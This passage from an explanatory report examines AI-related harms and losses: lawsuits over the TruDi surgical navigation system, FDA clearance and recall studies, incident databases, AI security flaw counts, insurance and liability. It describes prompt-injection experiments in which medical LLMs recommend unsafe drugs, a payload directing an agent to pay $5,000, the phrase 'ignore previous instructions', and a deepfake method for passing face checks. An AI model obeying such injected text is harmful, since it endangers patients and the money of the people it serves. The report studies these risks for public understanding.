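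Fernihough's suit, which makes the more detailed claims about the software, alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in TruDi "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned the company of unresolved problems, and that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters couldn't verify the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting documents from the public. The 80% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what Acclarent was measuring. Labelling 80% of structures correctly would be alarming if the errors included arteries, but less so if they were small differences in where a sinus wall begins.

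Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. Dean was a paid consultant to Acclarent from 2014 and received more than $550,000 through 2024, at least $135,000 of it related to TruDi. His lawyer said he couldn't comment because of patient privacy and the litigation.

Because the same surgeon performed both operations, the two strokes are weaker evidence of a software fault than they would be if the surgeons had been different. A software fault could explain both strokes, but so could something else the operations had in common, such as the equipment, the way staff set it up or the surgical technique. Before suing, Ralph asked a Texas court to make Acclarent testify so that she could find out whether to blame the surgeon, the specialist who monitored her nerves during the operation, or the device.

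The trial court agreed, but an appeals court overturned its order in June 2024 because Ralph hadn't shown why she needed the testimony before filing a lawsuit (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). Her lawyer had told the trial court that Dean's records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery", that the monitoring company thought everything was working properly, and that there had been a voluntary recall with little explanation of its cause. These were a lawyer's statements, and the appeals court made no finding about whether TruDi was defective.

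Ralph then sued in Dallas County, and Fernihough sued in federal court. Both cases were ongoing in February 2026, and neither seems to have reached a verdict since. On 21 September 2026 the Texas Fifth Court of Appeals rejected Acclarent's petition about disclosing blacked-out parts of documents, according to Asharq Al-Awsat. The article doesn't name the lawsuit, but it is probably Ralph's, because that court hears appeals from Dallas County. The decision didn't address who was responsible for the injuries.

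### Data that could settle the question

Three kinds of data would show much more than the FDA reports do:

- **Logs from the operations that went wrong.** These would need to include the software version, whether the surgeon was using the AI features, how well the scan was aligned with the patient, and what the screen showed at each moment.
- **The number of operations performed with each version.** This would turn the counts of reports into rates.
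- **A comparison by software version.** The fairest comparison would use the same hospitals and surgeons before and after the update, since hospitals that updated early may also have treated more difficult cases.

Comparing serious injuries alone would take a long time because they are rare. If the new version doubled the risk from 1 to 2 injuries in 10,000 operations, investigators would need about 235,000 operations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

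Location errors are probably more common than injuries and would be easier to study. Engineers could run the old and new software on the same recorded operations and compare the results. If both versions placed the instrument in the same wrong position, the update probably wouldn't have caused that error. If only the new version did, they could turn off the AI features and see whether the error disappeared. But this test would work only if the system had saved enough data, and it wouldn't show whether surgeons took more risks because they trusted the new features.

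### Reports about other AI devices

Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products. At least 115 of them, about 8%, mention problems with software, algorithms or programming. Some of the rest could still involve AI, because a nurse who reports a wrong reading may not know what produced it. Others could be about faults unrelated to AI, such as a broken cable.

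At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that no patient was harmed. It attributed some of the others to data display problems or user confusion. If Medtronic is right, the number of reports greatly overstates the number of AI errors. But Medtronic declined to explain each case in full, so outsiders cannot verify its conclusions.

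A June 2025 report claimed that Sonio Detect, which analyses ultrasound scans of fetuses, was labelling structures as the wrong body parts. The report doesn't mention any harm to a patient. The device's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report didn't indicate a safety issue.

### How 510(k) clearance works

Most AI-enabled devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance. The maker has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. It can use different technology if it doesn't raise new kinds of questions about safety and effectiveness and the maker provides evidence that it is as safe and effective as the predicate.

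The maker usually doesn't have to test the device on patients. It might instead run the software on stored scans and compare the results with doctors' readings. Devices without a predicate can go through the De Novo route, in which the maker must show safety and effectiveness without relying on a comparison to an earlier device. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which is stricter.

Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University in St. Louis, told Reuters that makers of AI devices satisfy the rules by citing older devices without AI as predicates. The new device can then become the predicate for another. The changes from one device to the next may be small, but after several steps a device can differ greatly from the last one tested on patients.

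This route avoids requiring a trial for every software change, which would be expensive and would delay improvements, including safety fixes. Stored scans are a reasonable way to test whether software can find a tumour, but they are less useful for a navigation system, whose safety also depends on how staff set it up and how surgeons respond to the screen.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) looked for clinical trials of every AI device on the FDA's list in December 2025. It found registered trials for 34 devices, and only three had trials that measured outcomes such as deaths, serious complications or quality of life. The title overstates this result, because the study relied on automated searches and trial links in FDA documents, which would miss a trial registered under another name. A trial measuring deaths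 would also make little sense for software that only sharpens an image. Still, 1,059 of the devices were for radiology, and the search found registered trials for only three of those.

The FDA has also lost some of the staff who could question a manufacturer's evidence. Current and former employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in its main unit for testing such devices were laid off or chose to leave in early 2025. Two former employees said the workload of some reviewers had nearly doubled. The US health department said the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and was still recruiting.

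### Whether untested devices have more recalls

In a recall, a maker removes or corrects a product that breaks FDA rules. The correction is often a software update. A recall doesn't mean the product has hurt anyone.

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. They found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices (6.3%), and 109 of them were for errors in diagnosis or measurement. A single recall notice that covered three devices counted as three recalls, so the number of separate problems was smaller than 182.

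Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about double the proportion reported for 510(k) devices in general. This figure measures how early recalls occurred, not how often, although Reuters described it as twice the "recall rate". The comparison may also exaggerate the difference, because many AI devices were new when the study ended and hadn't had time for a late recall. The study's survival analysis, which allows for this, still found that recalls came early, with about 3.4% of devices first recalled within a year, compared with roughly 1.6% a year over the next two years and 0.9% a year over the two after that.

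The study also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for the type of company, the clearance date and the medical specialty. The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly traded companies as for those from private ones. The researchers suggest that public companies may rush products to market, but these companies may also sell more units and so discover more faults.

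Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied how soon devices were recalled, using a statistical model that included more than 30 characteristics of each device. They also searched the FDA's incident reports and safety notices from 18 European countries. The table compares the two studies. A hazard ratio of 2 would mean that, at any given time, devices in one group were recalled at twice the rate of those in the other.

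| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Group with weaker evidence | No reported validation | Information on clinical studies missing |
| Association with recall | Odds ratio 2.8 | Hazard ratio 1.39 |
| 95% interval | 1.6 to 4.7 | 0.84 to 3.52 |

The second study also found a large difference before adjustment. Makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study, 7.2% of those with missing information and 2.6% of those with a study. Most of the difference disappeared after adjustment, and the interval for the adjusted ratio includes 1, the value that would mean no association. The study nevertheless reported an increased risk, because its threshold was only an 80% probability that the ratio was above 1. Its method also deliberately shrinks weak effects, so the true association could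 be larger than 1.39.

The strongest result in the second study was that makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but only 2.1% of standalone software. The adjusted hazard ratio was 4.45, with an interval from 1.92 to 10.66. Equipment can fail in many ways that have nothing to do with AI, so a recall of an AI-enabled scanner is weak evidence about its model.

Both studies started from the FDA's list and ended within three months of each other, so they confirm each other less than studies of different devices would. Both also relied on public documents, so they may have missed tests whose results a maker didn't publish. Even a reliable association wouldn't show that requiring clinical studies would prevent recalls. Careful makers may both run studies and write better software, so forcing careless makers to run studies might help less than expected from the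 figures.

### What causes the recalls

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compares the causes recorded for 162 recalls of AI devices with those for recalls of other 510(k) devices. The table shows the most relevant causes as shares of each group's recalls. The software-related group overlaps with the group of all other 510(k) devices.

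| Recorded cause | AI devices | Software-related devices | All other 510(k) devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software design | 42% | 32% | 7% |
| Device design | 8% | 15% | 14% |
| Still under investigation | 23% | 6% | 9% |
| Changes to software, labels, suppliers or processes | 7% | 5% | 5% |

Software design is the most common cause of AI device recalls, but AI devices differ less from other software in this respect than from medical devices in general. The category also combines model errors with ordinary programming mistakes, so it could include both a model that misses a tumour and a program that attaches the right result to the wrong patient. Manufacturers mostly determine the causes themselves, and they hadn't finished doing so for almost a quarter of the AI recalls.

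Only 11 of the AI recalls were due to changes in a product or its production, the category that seems closest to what the lawsuits allege about TruDi. But a maker could instead record a badly designed update under software design, so the true number may be higher.

### Attacks on medical AI

The failures described so far happened without an attacker. Researchers have shown that attackers could also manipulate medical AI by altering its inputs or poisoning its training data.

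In a 2019 experiment, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel trained a model to add lung tumours to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who didn't know about the manipulation diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with fake tumours, and found no cancer in 94% of those with real tumours removed. After the researchers warned them, they still misdiagnosed 60% of the scans with fake tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. An AI screening tool also misclassified the altered scans. With a hospital's permission, the researchers hid a small device in its network and intercepted scans, as an attacker could.

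A human check would have given little protection here, because the radiologists and the AI saw the same false scan. If the scanner added a digital signature and the hospital's software checked it, later changes would be revealed, unless the attacker had taken over the scanner itself.

A 2025 experiment published in *JAMA Network Open* tested prompt injection against LLMs giving medical advice. Researchers inserted malicious instructions into simulated patient conversations, and the models often recommended unsafe treatments, including drugs that can seriously harm a fetus. A real attacker would first need a way to insert the text, such as a malicious browser extension or a web page that the LLM reads. A doctor or pharmacist might stop a dangerous prescription, but nobody checks advice that a patient follows at home.

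Since March 2023, US law has required makers seeking authorisation for a device that can connect to the internet to plan how they will find and fix security flaws, provide updates, and list the device's software components. If an attacker compromised a library such as LiteLLM, this list would help a hospital find which of its devices contained it, but it wouldn't reveal a backdoor in a model's parameters. In draft guidance published in January 2025, the FDA asked makers to consider threats specific to AI, such as poisoned data and inputs designed to fool a model. The 2023 requirements generally don't cover older devices unless the maker changes them enough to need a new authorisation, and hospitals often keep equipment for many years.

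There seems to be no public report of a patient harmed by an attack on a medical AI component. Such an attack could be hard to recognise, because a missed tumour on an altered scan would look like an ordinary mistake by the radiologist or the software. Criminals can also make money from hospitals more easily by locking their computers and demanding a ransom. Those attacks have harmed patients without involving AI. After a 2024 attack on Synnovis, a company that processes blood tests for London hospitals, one hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

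## How often such losses occur, who reports them and who pays

The cases described so far became known because they were large, unusual or led to a lawsuit or inquiry, so they can't show how common such losses are. Nobody keeps a complete record. Public databases collect news stories, researchers count software flaws and attempted attacks, and insurers keep most of their claims data private. None of these sources shows how much organisations lose each year through AI or automated decisions.

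### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects published reports of harm involving AI, and editors turn them into entries. The first Bankr theft is number 1556, which gives a rough idea of how many cases the database had listed by May 2026. The entry for that theft is based on two articles, one of them by the testing firm Giskard. The database groups later cases with the same cause, harm and AI system under the first one, so a fault that recurs a hundred times may count as a single incident.

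The number of reports about an incident is a poor guide to the size of the loss. A 2016 entry about an unbalanced video game has 11 reports, compared with two for the Bankr theft. The database also lists the 2016 theft of more than $50 million from The DAO, an investment fund run by fixed code on a blockchain. Any total of the losses would depend on whether that theft counts as an AI incident.

The OECD's monitor relies more on automation. Software collects news reports, and AI writes the summaries and explains why each event qualifies. This covers more news than a few editors could read, but it introduces errors. The OECD entry on the Bankr theft values the stolen tokens at $150,000–200,000 in one paragraph and $155,000–180,000 in the next. OECD's *AI Deepfake Fraud and Military Facial Recognition Payment Risks in China* (2022) combines thefts from bank customers with a military unit's decision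 to stop using face payments. OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025) describes local government staff who clocked in for absent colleagues by wearing masks of the colleagues' faces, and it counts as one incident, just as a theft of millions would.

Both databases miss losses that the press never reports. A company that quietly repays its customers won't appear in either, nor will a patient who never learns that a model influenced their treatment. Counts can also rise because journalists have become more interested in AI.

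### Published software flaws

*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report from the security firm Trend Micro by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues, counts AI-related entries in the CVE catalogue, the list of software flaws that includes EchoLeak. There were 2,130 such flaws published in 2025, up from 1,583 in 2024. The 2025 figure was 4.4% of all flaws published that year. The table shows the share of each type. The shares add up to more than 100% because one flaw can belong to several types.

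| Type | Flaws, 2018–2025 | Share of AI flaws | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips and other AI hardware | 3,127 | 51.4% | +21.6% |
| Machine-learning frameworks | 1,624 | 26.7% | +52.2% |
| LLM tools and applications | 1,243 | 20.4% | +80.4% (419 to 756) |
| Software that runs or checks models | 876 | 14.4% | +76.1% |
| Data pipelines | 755 | 12.4% | −11.4% |
| Agents | 363 | 6.0% | +255.4% (74 to 263) |
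| AI supply chain | 114 | 1.9% | +100% (26 to 52) |
| MCP servers, which connect LLMs to tools | 102 | 1.7% | 95 in 2025, almost none before |

More than half of the flaws are in hardware and its drivers. Many of these are memory errors of a kind that programmers have made for decades, and they would be just as dangerous on a computer not used for AI. Prompt injection accounts for a small share of the flaws.

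The count also depends on how thoroughly people look for flaws. It rose from 194 in 2020 to 539 in 2021, largely because Google audited its own machine-learning framework, TensorFlow. The growth in flaws affecting agents could reflect more agents, more researchers testing them, or worse security. Trend Micro chose the entries with a keyword search and had an LLM check the results, so some classifications may be wrong.

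Of the 3,257 AI flaws with a severity score, 49% were high or critical. Another 2,829 had no score, so the share of all these flaws that are high or critical could be anywhere from 26% to 73%. Severity is also an estimate of what an attacker could do. EchoLeak scored highly but has no known victim. Zillow's pricing and Australia's income averaging cost hundreds of millions of dollars but would never get a CVE entry, because neither was a security flaw in a product.

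### Attempted attacks found on the web

Two groups searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for prompt injections. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion pages collected in October 2025 for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions". They then removed matches from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

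Website operators had placed 80.6% of these injections on their own sites, so most were not attacks in the usual sense. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and other posts by users, where an outsider can attack visitors to somebody else's site. Many operators apparently wanted to keep AI systems from copying their pages or to find out which visitors were bots. The most common instruction in the wider collection, which added results from two other search services, was to return random numbers. The operators' share includes some malicious pages, however, because criminals can also run their own sites.

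Khodayari and colleagues tested whether 13 models would follow the injections when summarising a page. Smaller models complied in up to 8% of the tests on plain text. When the model received the page with its formatting codes, which show where hidden text comes from, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

A similar search that Google reported in April 2026 found pranks, attempts to get a business recommended, and a few injections that tried to steal data or delete files. The malicious injections seemed crude, and Google saw little sign that criminals had adopted the methods researchers had published in 2025. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't give the counts. Without them, it's unclear whether the rise shows real growth, since an increase from 25 pages to 33, for example, could easily be chance.

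Some prompt injections have an obvious criminal purpose. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes one, found by the security firm Forcepoint, that gave an agent a PayPal link and step-by-step instructions for paying $5,000. The article doesn't report that any agent paid.

These searches probably miss the most dangerous attacks. A search for typical phrases would not have found the EchoLeak email or the Morse code message in the first Bankr theft. Common Crawl also leaves out private email and most social media, which were the routes for those two attacks.

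Security firms also have records that their products send back from customers' computers, which can show attempts that never appear on a public page. But a firm can count only the attacks its product recognises, and even ten thousand blocked emails may have caused no loss.

### Surveys and insurance claims

Surveys sometimes find that most companies had an "AI security incident" in the past year. The result depends heavily on the definition, which may include a blocked prompt injection, a fake video call, or an employee pasting a confidential document into a chatbot. Only some of these incidents involve an attack on an AI component, and many cause no loss.

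Asking whether a company had at least one incident makes rare events look common. If each employee has a 0.1% chance of causing an incident in a year, about 63% of companies with 1,000 employees will have at least one, but only about 10% of companies with 100 employees will. A survey of large companies could therefore report that most were affected even if each affected company had only one harmless incident. Measuring losses would require asking what each incident cost and how much the company recovered. Many surveys also come from firms that sell security products.

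Insurance claims are a closer measure of losses because they record money paid for specific ones. But they leave out uninsured losses and those too small to claim, and insurers rarely publish the details. Insurers may also not know which claims involved AI. For example, they may record a wrong dose as a malpractice claim without asking whether software suggested it. The insurance broker Aon says more than 90% of insured AI risk is in policies that don't mention AI, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times.

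### The Chinese facial recognition fraud

The largest known fraud that depended on deceiving an AI model seems to be one that Shanghai prosecutors made public in 2021. A group got past the face check on a government platform and used a shell company to issue fake tax invoices worth 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018.

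The group bought personal details and sharp photographs of faces on an online black market. They used an app to turn each photograph into a video of the person nodding, blinking and opening their mouth, the movements a face check requires to confirm that someone is really there. They then used a modified phone to send the system this video instead of the picture from its camera. The part of the system that compares faces may have worked correctly, because the face did belong to the person being impersonated. The check that the person was present failed, and the platform wrongly trusted the phone.

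The $76.2 million is the value written on the invoices, and the amount stolen is unknown. The newspaper says the group made "millions of yuan". Fanatical Futurist (2021) retold the story and wrote that the two had allegedly "netted" the full 500 million yuan, which would be more than fifty times as much if "millions" means less than 10 million.

The government's loss was also probably much smaller than the value of the invoices. Yuan (2021), evidently describing the same case, calls them ordinary value-added tax invoices. Businesses in China generally can't use these to reclaim value-added tax, but can use them as evidence of expenses, which lowers the tax on their profits. If customers had used every invoice this way and paid the standard 25% rate, the government would have lost 125 million yuan, or about $19 million. There seems to be no published figure for the actual loss.

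Yuan adds that the people who defeated the face check had helped others get into payment, security and shopping apps, and were held criminally liable for misusing personal information. The cost of those break-ins is also unknown. Biometric Update's *China's Supreme Court releases facial recognition violation cases in crackdown* describes a later case involving similar methods, in which a man bought images of about 130 people's faces in 2021 and used bypass software to unlock online gaming accounts.

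### Why large losses from attacks are scarce

Pustozerova and colleagues find extensive research on AI security but relatively few documented incidents in real use. Researchers and security firms may therefore have overstated the danger. Criminals still tend to prefer phishing, and most injections on the public web are crude. Even the Shanghai group used photographs it had bought and an app, rather than a mathematical attack on the face-matching model.

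It could also mean that the losses have yet to happen or that victims don't disclose them. Agents that can make payments or delete data have only recently come into wide use. A theft like the one EchoLeak made possible might leave no sign that the victim would notice, and many companies that discover a theft have no duty to tell the public.

Weak disclosure explains the lack of reported small losses better than the lack of reported large ones. Since December 2023, companies listed in the United States have generally had to disclose a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. A private firm or a foreign government could still hide a loss of $500 million, but it seems unlikely that many such losses have stayed secret. Attackers therefore probably haven't made much money so far by manipulating models.

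The danger could still grow, because an attacker can take only what an agent can reach, and agents may gain access to more. Google expects attacks to grow as agents become more capable and criminals use AI to lower their costs. If companies give agents control of much larger sums and thefts stay rare, the case that the risk was overstated will be much stronger.

### Duties to report

In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require organisations in fields such as energy, water, finance and healthcare to report a serious cyber incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These requirements begin when CISA's detailed rules take effect. CISA proposed the rules in 2024 but missed its October 2025 deadline for finishing them.

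The law could reveal attacks on industrial AI that would otherwise stay private, although the public will see only anonymous summaries. It won't provide figures on ordinary errors, because it covers incidents in which somebody acts without authority. For example, the law generally doesn't require a report if a water utility's model misreads a sensor and floods a street.

The EU's AI Act covers both attacks and errors, but mainly for uses it classes as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk AI to be accurate enough for its purpose and to resist attacks such as tampering with its training data. Article 73 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to report serious incidents. These include deaths, serious damage to property and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider must normally report within 15 days, but within 10 after a death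 and within two after a disruption of infrastructure.

These duties begin at different times. Pustozerova and colleagues explain that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but that the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI, including Article 15. Those requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as welfare decisions and the control of infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

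The postponed requirements include keeping logs for at least six months. A provider may therefore have to report an incident in 2027 without having been required to keep the records that would explain it. Six months may also be too short, because an attacker who plants instructions in an agent's memory a little at a time could go unnoticed until the earliest logs are gone.

Few of the systems in the earlier cases would fall under the high-risk rules if used in Europe. The list of high-risk uses doesn't include house pricing, share trading or assistants that answer office questions. It does include welfare decisions, but the Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would probably apply to the Dutch risk model and not to Robodebt. Under a separate rule, makers of the largest general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

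Pustozerova and colleagues also note that no standard exists for reporting security incidents involving agents. An ordinary report might record what the user typed and what the model replied. The 23 experts they consulted would add the steps in between, such as which tools the agent used, what it read from and wrote to its memory, and which other agents gave it instructions. Such records could have shown whether Grok played any part in the second Bankr theft. But they could also contain passwords and customers' data, so a central collection would attract thieves.

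### Who is liable

In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia had to decide whether Air Canada was responsible for a mistake made by the chatbot on its website. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused him the refund. It argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, and that he could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site.

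The tribunal rejected both arguments in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The case was also simple, because one company had published the false information and one customer had relied on it. The PocketOS deletion involved PocketOS, the makers of the Cursor editor and of the model, and the hosting firm, and each could point to something another had done wrong. Disputes between such companies often depend on their contracts, which may limit a software supplier's liability to a small sum.

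### What insurance covers

A company that has to pay for an AI error may be able to claim on an ordinary insurance policy. Fenwick, a law firm, gives examples of how cyber and technology policies could cover AI losses. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026), written for companies that buy insurance, argues that insurance may also cover business interruption. The table combines their examples with others from National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*.

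| Loss involving AI | Policy that might cover it |
|---|---|
| Data breach | Cyber |
| Customer's claim over faulty software | Technology errors and omissions |
| Interrupted business | Cyber or property |
| Patient harmed by a doctor's mistake | Professional liability |
| Other injuries or property damage | General liability |

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from general liability policies. In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of them. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage, and harms such as libel in advertising. Another removes cover only for harms such as libel in advertising, and the third applies to harm from a company's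 products or finished work.

Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports a count of 4,078 state-level filing records for the exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force, compared with none in mid-2025. These records don't show how many customers have lost cover. An insurer that files one form in 40 states could account for 40 records, and it may never add the form to a policy. The count comes from a company that sells insurance to contractors and may benefit if they worry about gaps in their cover.

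The reach of the exclusions is unclear. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition, which covers a trained model with "the ability to create content or responses". An LLM clearly meets this definition, and fixed rules like Knight's don't. A sepsis model that produces only a number is harder to classify, because an insurer could call the number a response. The insurer Berkley goes further and excludes claims arising from anyone's actual or alleged use of any AI. But courts usually interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer that wrote it, so a very broad exclusion may be hard to enforce.

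The National Law Review article gives the example of an AI scribe that adds a false statement to a patient's notes. If a doctor reads the notes and misses the error, the patient's claim looks like ordinary malpractice, which professional liability insurance should cover. If the false note automatically fills in a prescription, the insurer may dispute the claim because no professional made a decision.

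Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one fault in a widely used model could affect thousands of customers at once. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year, expects to pay $10 million. If the losses are independent, it will very rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the customers use the same model and it has a 1% chance of failing for everyone, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in a year when the model fails.

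Some insurers now sell cover for AI. The reinsurer Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times. That would be more than enough for most of the agent failures described earlier, but Zillow lost about eleven times that amount on houses. The founder of one specialist AI insurer told the newspaper that the largest AI developers want billions of dollars of cover, which isn't available anywhere.

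Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wrote to insurers in October 2026 that excluding AI would create uncertainty and more disputes. It said it would advise clients to look for cover elsewhere. Marsh represents the companies that buy insurance, so it has an interest in keeping cover broad. But it accepted that agents create new risks that insurers and their customers will have to work out together.

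Insurance could also prevent some losses. Insurers often test a model in simulations before covering it, and they could refuse to cover an agent that has no spending limit or can permanently delete its owner's backups. But they would have to keep checking, because a customer can change an agent's permissions after the policy begins.
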